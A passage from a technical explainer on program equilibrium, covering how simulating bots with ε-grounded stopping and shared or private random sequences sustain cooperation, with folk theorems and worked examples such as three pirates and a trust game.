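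Their program must do more than choose an action, because the players in their games have private information. In one of their examples, two countries dispute territory. Country 1 offers a split, but it doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little to satisfy a strong country 2, which then goes to war. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. So it keeps them out, and the countries fight a war whose costs both could have avoided.

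DiGiovanni and Clifton let players commit to disclose their information on condition that the others disclose theirs and stick to the agreed plan. Country 2 could then commit to admit the inspectors only if country 1's commitment ruled out attacking the weak point. Their folk theorem is that the equilibrium payoffs in such games are exactly those that are feasible with correlation and *interim individually rational*. The second condition means that each player, knowing only its own information, expects at least as much as it would get if the others shared their information among themselves and used it to punish that player. In earlier work by Françoise Forges, where players could make commitments but not disclose anything, the payoffs also had to give no player a reason to lie about its information. Verified disclosure makes that condition unnecessary.

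The theorem is about abstract commitments that identify one another exactly, as CliqueBots do, and so has the same fragility. The simulating program is a more robust way to implement these commitments. Roughly, if it receives a stopping signal, it discloses and plays its part of the plan. Otherwise it simulates all the others, continues with the plan if they all disclose and comply, and punishes if they don't. Because it simulates both what the others disclose and what they do, it can need stopping signals on two consecutive levels before all the simulations are certain to end. The device guarantees that the programs eventually halt, but they may run for a long time. At ε = 0.1, it takes 110 levels on average to get two consecutive stopping signals, and the number of runs multiplies from level to level.

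The programs form only an approximate equilibrium. If u is the highest payoff in the game, a player can gain at most

δ = u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

by deviating, which is about 23% of u at ε = 0.1 and 2% at ε = 0.01. The gain comes from the cases where the programs comply without checking.

Besides the device, this construction assumes that each program outputs its probability of playing each action, and that the others can read these probabilities. Cooper and colleagues point out that this makes the task much easier than for an ordinary ε-grounded bot, which receives only one sampled action. One simulation of each opponent is then enough to check that it is following the plan. Identifying the deviator still takes care, because several simulated opponents may depart from the plan at once.

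Private information in source code also poses a practical problem, because anyone who can read the code learns the information before any condition has been met. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents.

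### Watching one simulation together

The other method removes the branching. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suppose that the players all watch the same simulation of their whole interaction on a screen, rather than simulating one another separately, and then choose their actions.

A single simulation of this kind achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. If the simulated players have no screen of their own, a player who sees one knows that it is in the real game. Nobody will respond to what it does there, so it defects. The simulated players therefore need a screen too, on which they see a further simulation, and so on. To end the regress, the device refuses to run the next simulation with a small probability ε:

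```
to play the game:
    with probability ε: the history is empty
    otherwise: simulate the players playing the game,
               and take the history this returns
    show the history to all the players, who choose their actions
    add these actions to the history and return it
```

Only the real players' actions, which come last in the history, count toward the payoffs. Each level contains one new simulation regardless of the number of players, so the levels form a chain.

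As with two π-bots, the levels correspond to the rounds of a repeated game. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two settings are *strategically equivalent*, meaning that the same strategies give the players the same expected payoffs in both, once the totals in the repeated game are multiplied by ε. This holds for any base game, even if its payoffs are not additively separable, because all the players are always on the same level. In the earlier game of saying "left" or "right", players who alternate between the words therefore always match, which separate π-bots could not do.

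The folk theorem for repeated games therefore carries over. For any number of players, any feasible payoffs that give everyone strictly more than their minimax value can be achieved in equilibrium if ε is small enough. This includes mutual cooperation in the transfer game. The players see everyone's actions at every level, so player 1 can tell who defected first.

The theorem also covers unfair outcomes. For example, one player could threaten to defect forever unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only if the resulting equilibrium is better for all of them than the ordinary game, because each player must first hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate.

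The argument depends on the players being unable to tell a simulation from reality. A player who sees a history with 20 entries knows that 20 levels lie below it, but not how many lie above. The probability that the player's own level is real is ε. If ε is 1%, a defection directly affects real payoffs only 1% of the time. In the other 99%, the players one level up see it and can respond. The model also assumes that the players care only about real payoffs, even while simulated. Kovarik and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough agent could always find an experiment that exposes the simulation. If it could, the simulated rounds would stop mattering, as they do with a single screen.

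This problem doesn't come up in the formal model of program games. Cooper and colleagues describe their three-player programs as, very roughly, a decentralised version of the joint-simulation device, in which the programs use a shared random sequence to coordinate when they stop.

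## Cooperation when the programs share a random sequence

When a bot simulates several opponents, the simulations usually never end, because each run stops independently. An outside device could stop all the runs at the same depth. Cooper and colleagues, in a paper in the April 2025 proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, found a way for the programs to do this themselves. All the programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers, and the simulations end at the first number below ε. A program that runs another chooses which numbers to pass on, so it can make the other program stop sooner.

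### How the bot works

The bot first finds its time step, which is the position of the first entry below ε in the shared sequence. If the time step is 1, the bot plays its opening action. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, once for each earlier time step. The bot puts a program on an earlier time step by removing entries from the start of the sequence before giving it to the program.

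Cooper and colleagues write T for the number of entries before the first one below ε, so the bot is on time step T + 1:

```
T = number of shared entries before the first one below ε
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    s = the shared sequence without its first T + 1 − t entries
    for every player j:
        run player j's program on s, and
        record its action as player j's action on time step t
play π(all the recorded actions)
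```

The policy π now receives all players' actions from all earlier time steps. If T is 0, there are no such actions, and π returns the opening action.

Suppose three players submit this bot with ε = 0.1, and the shared sequence begins 0.48, 0.73, 0.91, 0.06, 0.35. The fourth entry is the first one below 0.1, so T = 3 and the real programs are on time step 4. They run all three programs on three shortened versions of the sequence:

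| Time step | Sequence the programs receive | Actions they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06, 0.35, … | None |
| 2 | 0.91, 0.06, 0.35, … | Time step 1 |
| 3 | 0.73, 0.91, 0.06, 0.35, … | Time steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 (real) | 0.48, 0.73, 0.91, 0.06, 0.35, … | Time steps 1, 2 and 3 |

A simulated program on time step 3 follows the same procedure. It finds that the third entry is the first one below 0.1 and runs all three programs on the sequences for time steps 1 and 2. Because every run on a given time step receives the same numbers, all the programs get the same history.

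### Why the simulations end

As with the chain of simulations between two FairBots, a number below ε eventually comes up with probability 1, so T is finite. Each simulated program receives at least one fewer entry than the program that runs it, but its sequence still includes the entry that stops the simulations, so its time step is lower. A program on time step 1 runs no simulations, so the simulations can be at most T levels deep.

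The players can use different values of ε for this. If the values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the program with 0.1 may stop at the latest entry in the sequence, and that entry limits the depth of all the simulations.

The programs also halt if one player submits some other program, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that this program doesn't run itself and that it removes at most a fixed number c of entries, possibly none, before it passes the sequence on. The sequence eventually contains c + 1 consecutive entries below ε. The program can't skip all of them at once, and any bot that it runs there stops immediately.

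### Storing results

The simulations end, but there can be an enormous number of them. With three players, a program on time step 2 runs 3 simulations, a program on time step 3 has 15 beneath it, and a program on time step 4 has 63. Counting the program's own run, the total is 4^T, so it quadruples with each further time step.

At ε = 0.1, each time step is 0.9 times as likely as the one before. The number of runs grows much faster than these probabilities shrink, so the expected number of runs is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite whenever at least two of the programs use an ε below 1/2.

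Almost all of these runs are duplicates. In the example above, the 63 simulations beneath each real program include only nine different ones, since there are three programs and three shortened sequences. A program can avoid the duplicates by *memoization*, which means storing the result of each simulation and reusing it. The nested runs must share the same store.

With n players, there are then at most nT simulations. For three players and ε = 0.1, the average is 27. The total time also depends on the policy π, which has to process a history that gets longer with each time step. If this takes time proportional to the k-th power of the history's length, the expected total time grows no faster than (1/ε)^(k+1). For a policy that reads through the history once, k is 1, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the expected time by at most about a hundred.

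### What a simulated program can find out

A program can't cooperate in simulations and defect only in the real game, because it can't tell the two apart. A simulated program's sequence is missing some entries, but those were independent of the ones that remain, so the program can't detect from the remaining entries that any are missing.

A program that receives 0.73, 0.91, 0.06, … can compute that it is on time step 3, but not whether a program on a later time step, such as 4 or 40, is simulating it. If it defects on step 3, it is usually in a simulation, and the defection appears in the histories of the programs on later time steps.

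### Grim trigger and other uses of memory

The full history makes grim trigger possible. A bot plays it if its policy returns D whenever the opponent's record contains a D.

This allows cooperation in some games where the ε-grounded FairBot can't sustain it. One is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, where an opponent gains by occasionally defecting against the FairBot. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the opponent defects on 5% of time steps, chosen with the shared sequence. Against the FairBot, it gets about 3.06, slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Against the grim-trigger bot, it gets about 2.22, because that bot defects if there is a single D anywhere in the history. Two grim-trigger bots are in equilibrium in this game if ε is at most 1/3, the same bound as in the repeated game.

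Win-stay, lose-shift also becomes possible. This strategy depends on the player's own last action, which the bot now knows because it simulates itself. In the three-player game where player 1 can transfer money between the other two, player 1 can now see from the history which of them defected first.

### Actions that depend on private numbers

Each program also has a private random sequence, which the other players' programs don't receive. Players need it to make unpredictable choices, because every program can read the shared sequence. In the earlier game, player 1 gets 2 if both players say "left" and 1 if both say "right". To hold player 1 to its minimax value of 2/3, player 2 has to say "left" a third of the time, in a way that player 1 can't predict. If player 2's program used the shared sequence for this, player 1's program could predict each choice, match it and average 4/3.

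But a program that simulates player 2's program doesn't have player 2's private numbers, so it can only use its own. The three programs in a three-player game could then record three different actions for player 2 on the same time step, and their histories would no longer agree.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by *screening* such actions. If player 2's program reads a private number during a simulation, the simulating program records a marker, R₂, instead of the resulting action. All the programs record the same marker, so their histories still agree.

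The marker appears whenever the program reads a private number, even if it then ignores that number. Passing the private sequence on to another simulation doesn't count as reading it. Ideally, the marker would appear only if the action depended on the private numbers, but no general procedure can determine this for every program.

The policy can treat a marker as a defection. The other players then have to recognise the punishment as justified. Suppose player 3's program reads a private number on time step 1, and player 2's program finds the marker in its history and defects on time step 2. Player 2's program hasn't read any private numbers itself, so its D is recorded as usual. On time step 3, player 1's program finds the marker R₃ followed by player 2's D, which shows that player 3 deviated first.

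Filan thought it would be hard to get players to agree on this rule, because a player might naturally consider its private random numbers its own business. Oesterheld accepted the point and said that private randomness needn't be punished where it does no harm. He also gave an example of harmful randomness. If someone can steal any one of 20 resources, and the others can only prevent the theft by guarding the right one, a thief who chooses at random is hard to stop.

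Sometimes a player has a good reason to keep a choice secret, such as its choice of password. If it uses the shared sequence to choose, all the other programs can work out the password. Oesterheld answered that a player who used the password to steal something would be deviating, and the others could punish that. Filan added that the theft might instead be part of the equilibrium.

### Any payoffs above the minimax values

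The real programs all receive the same sequence, so they are always on the same time step. They also have the same history, and they respond to it as players would in the last round of a repeated game. Each player's expected payoff is therefore exactly ε times its expected total in the repeated game, whatever the payoffs of the base game.

The correspondence requires all but one of the players to use these bots with a common ε. The remaining player may submit any program, as long as the programs still halt. That program also translates into a strategy for the repeated game. After a given history, the strategy plays each action in round t with the same probability as the program does on time step t. In this version of the repeated game, the players receive a shared random number each round and can hide an action behind a marker. If the remaining player can't profit by switching strategies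 in the repeated game, they can't profit by switching programs in the program game.

Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem. For any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give every player strictly more than its minimax value, these bots have an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs if ε is small enough. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, this one covers outcomes that require coordinated randomness, such as 1.5 each in the left-or-right game. It doesn't cover payoffs where some player gets exactly its minimax value.

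The proof begins by finding a fixed sequence of actions that gives the agreed payoffs on average. In the left-or-right game with ε = 0.1, both players can say "left", "right", "right", "left", "right", "left" and so on, choosing each word to correct the imbalance so far. Each then gets exactly 1.5 on average. Simply alternating between the two words doesn't quite work, because the game is slightly more likely to end in an odd round.

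The rest of the sequence should also never become so bad for one player that the player would prefer the punishment. In this example, each player's expected payoff from any round onwards stays between about 1.44 and 1.56. A 1991 lemma by Eric Maskin and Drew Fudenberg guarantees that such a sequence exists for any feasible payoffs when ε is small.

The bots follow the sequence until one player departs from it, and then hold that player to its minimax value for good. Suppose the agreed payoffs exceed every player's minimax value by more than 2δ, and the sequence never lets a player's expected payoff for the remaining rounds drop by more than δ. A player who deviates then loses more than δ in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is (1 − ε)/ε, so deviating doesn't pay if

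δ(1 − ε)/ε ≥ M,

where M is the most that any player could gain in a single round. This holds once ε is small enough.

The punishers may have to randomise privately, which puts markers in the history, but by then the policy no longer depends on what they did. A more forgiving policy could punish a deviator only until the deviator is worse off than if it had complied, treating any of the deviator's actions hidden behind markers as the worst case possible.

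Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists often regard folk theorems as good news, but that he has "very mixed feelings" about them. A player's minimax value can be very low, so many of the equilibria are bad for somebody. Filan added that having more equilibria makes it harder for the players to coordinate on one. Oesterheld thought the shared sequence helps in one way, by letting players average between any two equilibria. They can then look for a compromise within a continuous range instead of choosing among a few separate points.

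### Three pirates and a lawyer

In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate (C), defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share (D), or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split (L). The table shows every combination of actions, ignoring which pirate takes which.

| Pirate 1 | Pirate 2 | Pirate 3 | Gold for pirates 1, 2 and 3 |
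|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | 10, 10, 10 |
| L | C | C | 9, 10, 10 |
| D | C | C | 14, 0, 0 |
| D | L | C | 14, 0, 0 |
| D | D | C | 14, 14, 0 |
| D | D | L | 14, 14, 0 |
| D | D | D | 14, 14, 0 |
| L | L | C, D or L | 9, 9, 9 |

At most two pirates can defect successfully and take 14 pieces each. If all three defect, the two with the lowest numbers succeed. The defectors drop the rest of the gold in the sea. One lawyer can't stop a defector, because the pirate who hired the lawyer has no gold left to pay with. Two lawyers can enforce the fair split whatever the third pirate does.

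Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the ordinary game, since each pirate could get 14 by defecting alone. But any two pirates can hold the third to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so nobody's minimax value is above 9. (It is exactly 9 for pirates 1 and 2, but 0 for pirate 3 because the other two can both defect.) So the bots can sustain 10 pieces each by the folk theorem.

A simple policy achieves this. Each bot plays C if every action in its history is C, and L otherwise. If all three pirates submit this bot, they open with C and no other action ever enters the history, so they always cooperate.

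Now suppose that one pirate submits a different program. What it gets depends on the time step of its first action other than C:

- If the real game ends before that time step, everyone cooperates and the pirate gets 10.
- If the real game ends on that very time step, the others still cooperate, and the pirate gets at most 14.
- If the real game ends later, both other bots have the deviation in their histories and hire lawyers, so the pirate gets 9.

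The third case is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the second, because after any time step the game ends with probability ε and continues with probability 1 − ε. The pirate gains at most 4 in the second case and loses 1 in the third. Deviating therefore doesn't raise its expected payoff if (1 − ε)/ε ≥ 4, or equivalently ε ≤ 1/5. At ε = 0.1, a deviation is nine times as likely to come too early as to succeed.

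| Pirate 1's program, at ε = 0.1 | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The same bot as the others | 10 |
| Defects only on time step 5 | 9.67 |
| Always defects | 9.5 |
| Defects with probability 5%, using a private number | 9.12 |

The program in the last row does worst, although it rarely defects. It reads a private number on every time step, so even its first action appears as a marker. The bots respond to anything other than C by hiring lawyers, so pirate 1 gets 9 unless the game ends on time step 1. If the program had used the shared sequence to decide when to defect, the others would have responded only after it actually defected.

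The punishment works only if both of the other pirates hire a lawyer at the same time. The shared sequence ensures this by giving their programs identical histories. With only private randomness, one program's simulations might contain the defection while the other's don't, and mutual cooperation then breaks down.

The equilibrium protects against only one deviator at a time. If pirates 1 and 2 both submit DefectBot, they get 14 each, whatever pirate 3's program does.

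### Where a shared sequence could come from

The simplest source would be a central party that generates the numbers and gives them to all the players. Filan pointed out that many public sources of randomness already exist, but players would have to agree on which one to use and how to turn its output into numbers to compare with ε. He found this "really sad", since the programs were supposed to need little coordination. Oesterheld agreed that this is a disadvantage of the new bots compared with the original ε-grounded ones.

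If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, although they no longer correspond to a single repeated game. Three pirates who use the policy above would still cooperate with one another, because their histories would contain only C. They would also cooperate if they used different public sequences, but they could no longer rely on punishing a defector together.

The players can also produce the shared sequence themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player pick a random sequence and write it into its program. The programs then add the sequences together entry by entry and keep only the part after the decimal point, so that 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. If the other players choose their sequences uniformly at random, the sum is also uniformly random, so a player can't bias it through its own choice of sequence.

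Nobody can write an endless sequence into a program, so in practice each player would include a *seed*, a short string of random bits. The programs combine the seeds and feed the result to a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short string into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. They can combine the seeds with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever an odd number of the seeds have a 1. For example, the seeds 1011, 0110 and 1100 give 0001. If player 1 picks a different seed, the result changes, but all 16 possible four-bit results remain equally likely as long as another player has chosen its seed at random.

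The programs would also need an agreed way to find the seeds in each other's code, which brings back a little of the dependence on text that simulation was meant to avoid. A simulated program mustn't have access to the original seeds, because it could then recompute the full sequence and detect that entries were missing from the one it received.

Another weakness of finite seeds is that they limit how high the time step can go, since seeds of k bits can produce only 2^k sequences. A program at the highest possible time step can rule out being in a simulation, because no program could be simulating it from a higher one. It can therefore defect without being punished. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection could then spread back to every earlier time step, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

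To exploit this weakness, a player has to find the highest time step by checking the possible sequences. With 20-bit seeds, an ordinary computer could quickly check all of the roughly one million sequences. At ε = 0.1, the highest time step would be around 130. With 128-bit seeds, the search would be infeasible. Cooper and colleagues note that the possible gain tends to zero as the seeds get longer. They hope that long seeds would make the weakness very hard to exploit in practice, but they leave the details to future work.

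## Cooperation when each program has only private randomness

Players who can't agree on a shared random sequence can still use almost the same bot. Cooper and colleagues also study program games in which each program receives a single random sequence, independent of everyone else's. The bot finds its time step in its own sequence, and it gives shortened versions of that sequence to the programs it simulates:

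```
T = number of entries in this program's own sequence
    before the first one below ε
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    s = this program's own sequence without its first T + 1 − t entries
    for every player j:
        run player j's program on s, and
        record its action as player j's action on time step t
play π(all the recorded actions)
```

If the policy π has to randomise, it can use the first T + 1 entries of the same sequence. Private numbers no longer have markers, because the simulating program supplies every random number that a simulated program reads.

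The simulations end under the same conditions as before, and when ε is small, the programs again have to store the results to keep the expected running time finite. The players no longer need a public source of random numbers, or seeds that the programs can find in each other's code. But without this shared randomness, they lose the ability to cooperate in some games.

### Separate copies of the repeated game

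Suppose the three pirates submit these bots with ε = 0.1, and the programs receive the following sequences:

| Program | Its own sequence | Its time step |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1's | 0.31, 0.08, … | 2 |
| Pirate 2's | 0.48, 0.73, 0.91, 0.06, 0.35, … | 4 |
| Pirate 3's | 0.05, … | 1 |

Pirate 2's bot runs all three programs on time steps 1, 2 and 3 and gives them all numbers from pirate 2's sequence, so their histories match, as they would with a shared sequence. In effect, pirate 2's bot plays three rounds of a repeated game in simulation and then makes its real move in the fourth. Pirate 1's bot simulates one round of a different repeated game, and pirate 3's bot opens without simulating anything. All three real programs are on the same time step in only about one game in 271.

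Pirate 1's real program uses pirate 1's random numbers, but the copy of it that pirate 2's bot simulates uses pirate 2's. If the program randomises, the program and its copy can act differently. A simulated action is therefore a sample of what the opponent might do, as it was for the original two-player bot. The new bot collects one sample for each earlier time step.

Several samples are more informative than one if each is a fresh draw. Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, using a new random number on each time step, and the other two bots hire lawyers if their history contains any defection. At ε = 0.1, each of these two bots has a defection in its history 87% of the time. Pirate 1 then gets about 9.97 gold pieces on average, slightly less than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

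### One random number for every time step

Pirate 1 can do better with a program whose actions are the same on every time step. This program finds the first entry below ε in the sequence it receives and defects if the next entry is below some number q. Otherwise it cooperates.

In the example, the first entry below 0.1 in pirate 2's sequence is 0.06, and the next entry is 0.35. Pirate 2's bot and the programs it simulates remove only entries before the 0.06, so pirate 1's program reads the 0.35 in every simulation, however deeply nested. With q = 3/4, it defects on all three time steps. If the entry had been 0.8 instead of 0.35, it would have cooperated on all three, so three samples give pirate 2's bot no more information than one.

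If the pirates' bots are supposed to cooperate with certainty, a bot whose history contains only cooperation has to cooperate, because it would have the same history if nobody had deviated. Pirate 2's bot can therefore punish pirate 1 with probability at most 3/4. The same goes for pirate 3's bot, which uses a different sequence, so the two bots punish independently of each other and of what pirate 1's real program does. (A bot on time step 1 has no history and can't punish at all, so the exact limit is 3/4 × (1 − ε). The following calculation ignores this, which favours the punishers.)

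Suppose first that the other two punish by hiring lawyers, which works only if both do it. Pirate 1's payoffs are:

| What pirates 2 and 3 do | Probability | If pirate 1 cooperates (1/4) | If pirate 1 defects (3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hire lawyers | 9/16 | 9 | 9 |
| Only one hires a lawyer | 6/16 | 10 | 14 |
| Neither hires a lawyer | 1/16 | 10 | 14 |

Unless both hire lawyers, pirate 1 gets 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 14 = 13 on average. Its expected payoff is therefore

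9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10¾.

Now suppose that they punish by defecting. Pirate 1 has the lowest number, so it gets 14 whenever it defects, whatever the others do. When it cooperates, it gets 10 if neither of the others defects, which has probability 1/16, and nothing otherwise. That makes

3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 = 10 21/32.

Both results are above 10. The punishers can't do better by mixing the two punishments, because a single lawyer achieves nothing. Cooper and colleagues show that any mixture leaves pirate 1 with at least some weighted average of the two results. So pirate 1 gains no matter how the others respond, and the bots can't sustain mutual cooperation.

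The choice of q matters. These are pirate 1's payoffs for other values, again ignoring ε:

| Pirate 1 defects with probability | Others punish with lawyers | Others punish by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.9 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Defecting is a harsh punishment for a pirate who rarely defects, because in most of the games where the others punish it, its real program happens to cooperate and it ends up with nothing. Hiring lawyers doesn't deter such a pirate, because the two bots seldom both hire one in the same game, but it does deter a pirate who almost always defects. When q is between about 0.69 and 0.88, neither punishment deters pirate 1, even if the others know q in advance.

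At ε = 0.1, with the others hiring lawyers, the program that uses one number for all time steps earns 11.18, and the program that draws a new number each time earns 9.97. If all the programs received the same sequence, the program that uses one number would earn only 9.63, because both punishments would occur in the same games, exactly those where pirate 1 defects (except on time step 1). Without a shared sequence, the pirates can still all hire lawyers, which is an equilibrium even when they choose their actions directly, but it gives them only 9 each.

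### The condition for an equilibrium

The pirate's trick works against these bots in any game. A player can write a program that deviates with some probability q and uses the same random number on every time step. Each of the other players can then punish it with probability at most q, independently of the others and of whether the program deviates. So agreed payoffs can be an equilibrium only if the players have punishments that make every deviation of this kind unprofitable, whatever q is.

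As a formula, each player i's agreed payoff v_i has to satisfy

v_i ≥ min over S′ of max over q and s′_i of u_i( (1 − q)s_i + q s′_i ; (1 − q)s_j + q S′_j(s′_i) for each j ≠ i ).

The symbols mean the following:

- s_i and s_j are the strategies that the players have agreed on, and v_i is player i's expected payoff if everyone follows them.
- s′_i is the strategy that player i switches to when it deviates, and q is the probability of deviating, anywhere from 0 to 1.
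- S′_j(a) is player j's response to a deviating player i whose simulated action is a. S′ stands for the complete set of such responses, one for each other player and each action.
- S′_j(s′_i) is the average of these responses, weighted by how likely each action is under s′_i. Written out, it is the sum of s′_i(a) S′_j(a) over all actions a.
- u_i is player i's expected payoff when all the players draw their actions independently from the strategies in the brackets.

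The minimum comes first because the responses are part of the submitted programs, so player i can read them and choose the best q and s′_i against them.

Cooper and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of these bots satisfies this condition for each player. The equilibrium payoffs must also be feasible without correlation, since the programs share no random numbers to coordinate with. This rules out the compromise of 1.5 each in the game of saying "left" or "right".

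They also prove a near converse. The bots can sustain any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and satisfy the condition with a small margin. The margin requires that deviating with probability q costs player i at least λq, for some fixed λ above 0. In the formula, this means adding λq to u_i before taking the maximum. (The paper's own statement subtracts λq, but its proof needs the margin to have a plus sign.)

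The proof constructs bots that never have to draw an action at random. If a player should choose each of two actions half the time, its bot can play one on odd time steps and the other on even ones, with small adjustments to get the frequencies exactly right. The other players can read this rule in the code, but they don't know which time step the real program will be on, so its action is as unpredictable to them as a coin flip. The time step is known inside a simulation, so a bot can compare each simulated action with the one the rule prescribes and detect even a single departure.

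Once a bot detects that player i departed from its rule, it responds to player i's latest simulated action with the punishment S′_j. As ε tends to zero, a bot becomes less likely to be on time step 1, where it has no history, so the chance of detecting a deviation approaches q, or exceeds q if the deviator draws new numbers on each time step.

Requiring a margin excludes some equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of these bots that always defect are in equilibrium, and each player gets its minimax value of 1. A player who "deviates" by defecting as usual loses nothing, because the opponent has no harsher punishment than defection, so the payoffs satisfy the necessary condition but not the version with a margin. The folk theorem for a shared sequence has a similar gap.

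### A test for small deviations

Checking the full condition involves searching over all possible punishments and values of q. Taking q to be very small gives a simpler test that can rule out many outcomes.

If q is small, two players almost never depart from the agreed strategies in the same game. The chance of that is on the order of q², which is negligible compared with q. So player i's expected payoff changes by approximately q times

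[u_i(s′_i, others as agreed) − v_i] + the sum over j ≠ i of [u_i(s′_j, others as agreed) − v_i].

The first bracket is what player i gains by deviating if nobody punishes. Each other bracket is the change in player i's payoff when player j alone plays a punishment s′_j and everyone else, including player i, plays as agreed. If the total is positive even when every s′_j is the worst for player i, player i gains from a small deviation, and these bots can't sustain the payoffs.

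Cooper and colleagues apply this test to a game of trust. Player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. Sending doubles the money to 6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all of it, or be fair and return 4. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

The players would like to agree that player 1 sends and player 2 is fair, for payoffs of 4 and 2. If player 2 is greedy without being punished, it gains 4. The worst that player 1 can do to a fair player 2 is keep the money, which lowers player 2's payoff by only 2. The gain and loss sum to 4 − 2 = 2, which is positive, so the arrangement fails.

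The exact payoff shows how far player 2 would go. Suppose its program is greedy with probability q, using one number for all time steps, and player 1's bot keeps the money whenever its history contains a greedy action. Ignoring ε, player 1 sends with probability 1 − q, and player 2 gets

(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

This is largest at q = 1/4, where player 2 gets 2.25 instead of 2. Player 1 then gets exactly 3, so it is no better off than if it had kept its money.

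Letting player 2 be greedy some of the time doesn't fix this. Suppose the players agree that player 2 will be fair with probability f. When player 1 sends, player 2 expects 6 − 4f, so it gains 4f by always being greedy and loses 6 − 4f if player 1 keeps the money. A small deviation pays unless 4f ≤ 6 − 4f, so f can be at most 3/4. But player 1 expects 4f from sending, which exceeds 3 only if f is above 3/4. The same limit applies if player 1 sends only some of the time, because both sides of the inequality shrink in proportion. These bots therefore can't sustain any agreement that gives player 1 more than 3, although some other simulating programs can.

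In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the test gives the same limit as for the ε-grounded FairBot. Mutual cooperation fails if T − R is greater than R − S, as it is with payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0. Two grim-trigger bots could sustain cooperation in that game with a shared sequence. With private sequences, grim trigger's long memory doesn't help against a program that acts the same on every time step, because the history contains either only cooperation or only defection. The grim-trigger bot then acts as the ε-grounded FairBot would, and a player who defects one time in six again gets about 3.08 instead of 3.

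Passing the test doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, because larger deviations may still be profitable. The pirates' agreement passes easily. A pirate who defects gains 4, but each of the other two can reduce its payoff by 10 by defecting while it cooperates, and 4 − 10 − 10 = −16. The profitable deviation appears only when q is near 3/4, where the pirates often act out of turn together. The test also shows why lawyers don't deter small deviations. It counts each punisher separately, and one lawyer alone doesn't reduce the deviator's payoff.

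### When the actions don't interact

The problem in all these games arises because a deviation and its punishments happen independently. It doesn't matter whether they happen together if payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action. A player's expected payoff then depends only on how often each player takes each action, not on how often particular combinations occur.

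With separable payoffs, each player's expected payoff in the program game is therefore ε times its expected total in the repeated game, even though the bots play out different copies of it. Equilibria carry over from the repeated game as they did with a shared sequence, and Cooper and colleagues obtain a folk theorem for games with separable payoffs. If ε is small enough, the bots can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax value. The theorem covers only payoffs that are feasible without correlation, but in these games that includes all feasible payoffs, because coordinating random choices can't change the expected payoffs.

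The pirate's trick stops working when payoffs are separable. A player who deviates with probability q then gets exactly q times the gain and q times the loss from always deviating, so if always deviating doesn't benefit the player, deviating with a smaller probability doesn't either. The pirates' payoffs aren't separable, because the effect of one lawyer depends on whether there is a second.

### Catching the first defector

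The three-player game in which player 1 can move money between the other two has separable payoffs. A defector there gains 5 and loses 3 for each of the two punishments. Unlike the original π-bots, the new ones have a history that shows who defected first, so they can use these policies:

- Player 1 cooperates if neither of the others has defected. Otherwise it takes 3 from whichever of them defected first.
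- Players 2 and 3 cooperate if nobody has defected, and otherwise defect.

Suppose player 2 submits a program that always defects, and player 1's bot is on time step 4. In the bot's history, player 2 defects and player 3 cooperates on time step 1. Both defect on time steps 2 and 3, because the simulated player 3 is punishing player 2. Player 1's bot therefore takes the money from player 2.

If player 2's program defects with probability q, each of the other bots punishes it with probability at least q(1 − ε). Player 2 gains at most

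5q − (3 + 3)q(1 − ε) = 5q − 6q(1 − ε).

The gain from defecting is negative when ε is below 1/6, and the same calculation applies to player 3. Player 1 has no reason to deviate because its own action doesn't affect its payoff. So for any ε below 1/6, the bots sustain mutual cooperation and every player gets 6. At ε = 0.1, for example, a player who always defects gets 5.6 instead of 6.

The other two bots often don't both punish player 2 in the same game. Suppose ε = 0.1 and player 2 defects half the time, using the same random number at every time step. Each of the other bots then punishes it in 45% of games, but both do so in only about 20%. In the pirates' game, a punishment that depends on two players acting together would be much weaker. Here player 2 loses 3 for each punishment separately, or 2.7 on average in total, more than the 2.5 it gains by defecting.

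Player 2 does worse if it draws a new number on each time step. If it then defects 5% of the time, it gains 0.25 on average, but each of the others has a defection in its history 31% of the time. Together, the others reduce player 2's payoff by about 1.86.

If player 3 replaced its bot with CooperateBot, all three players would still get 6. But this would not be an equilibrium, because player 3 would no longer punish anyone. At ε = 0.1, player 2 could then gain 2.3 by always defecting.

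### Checking a player who is supposed to randomise

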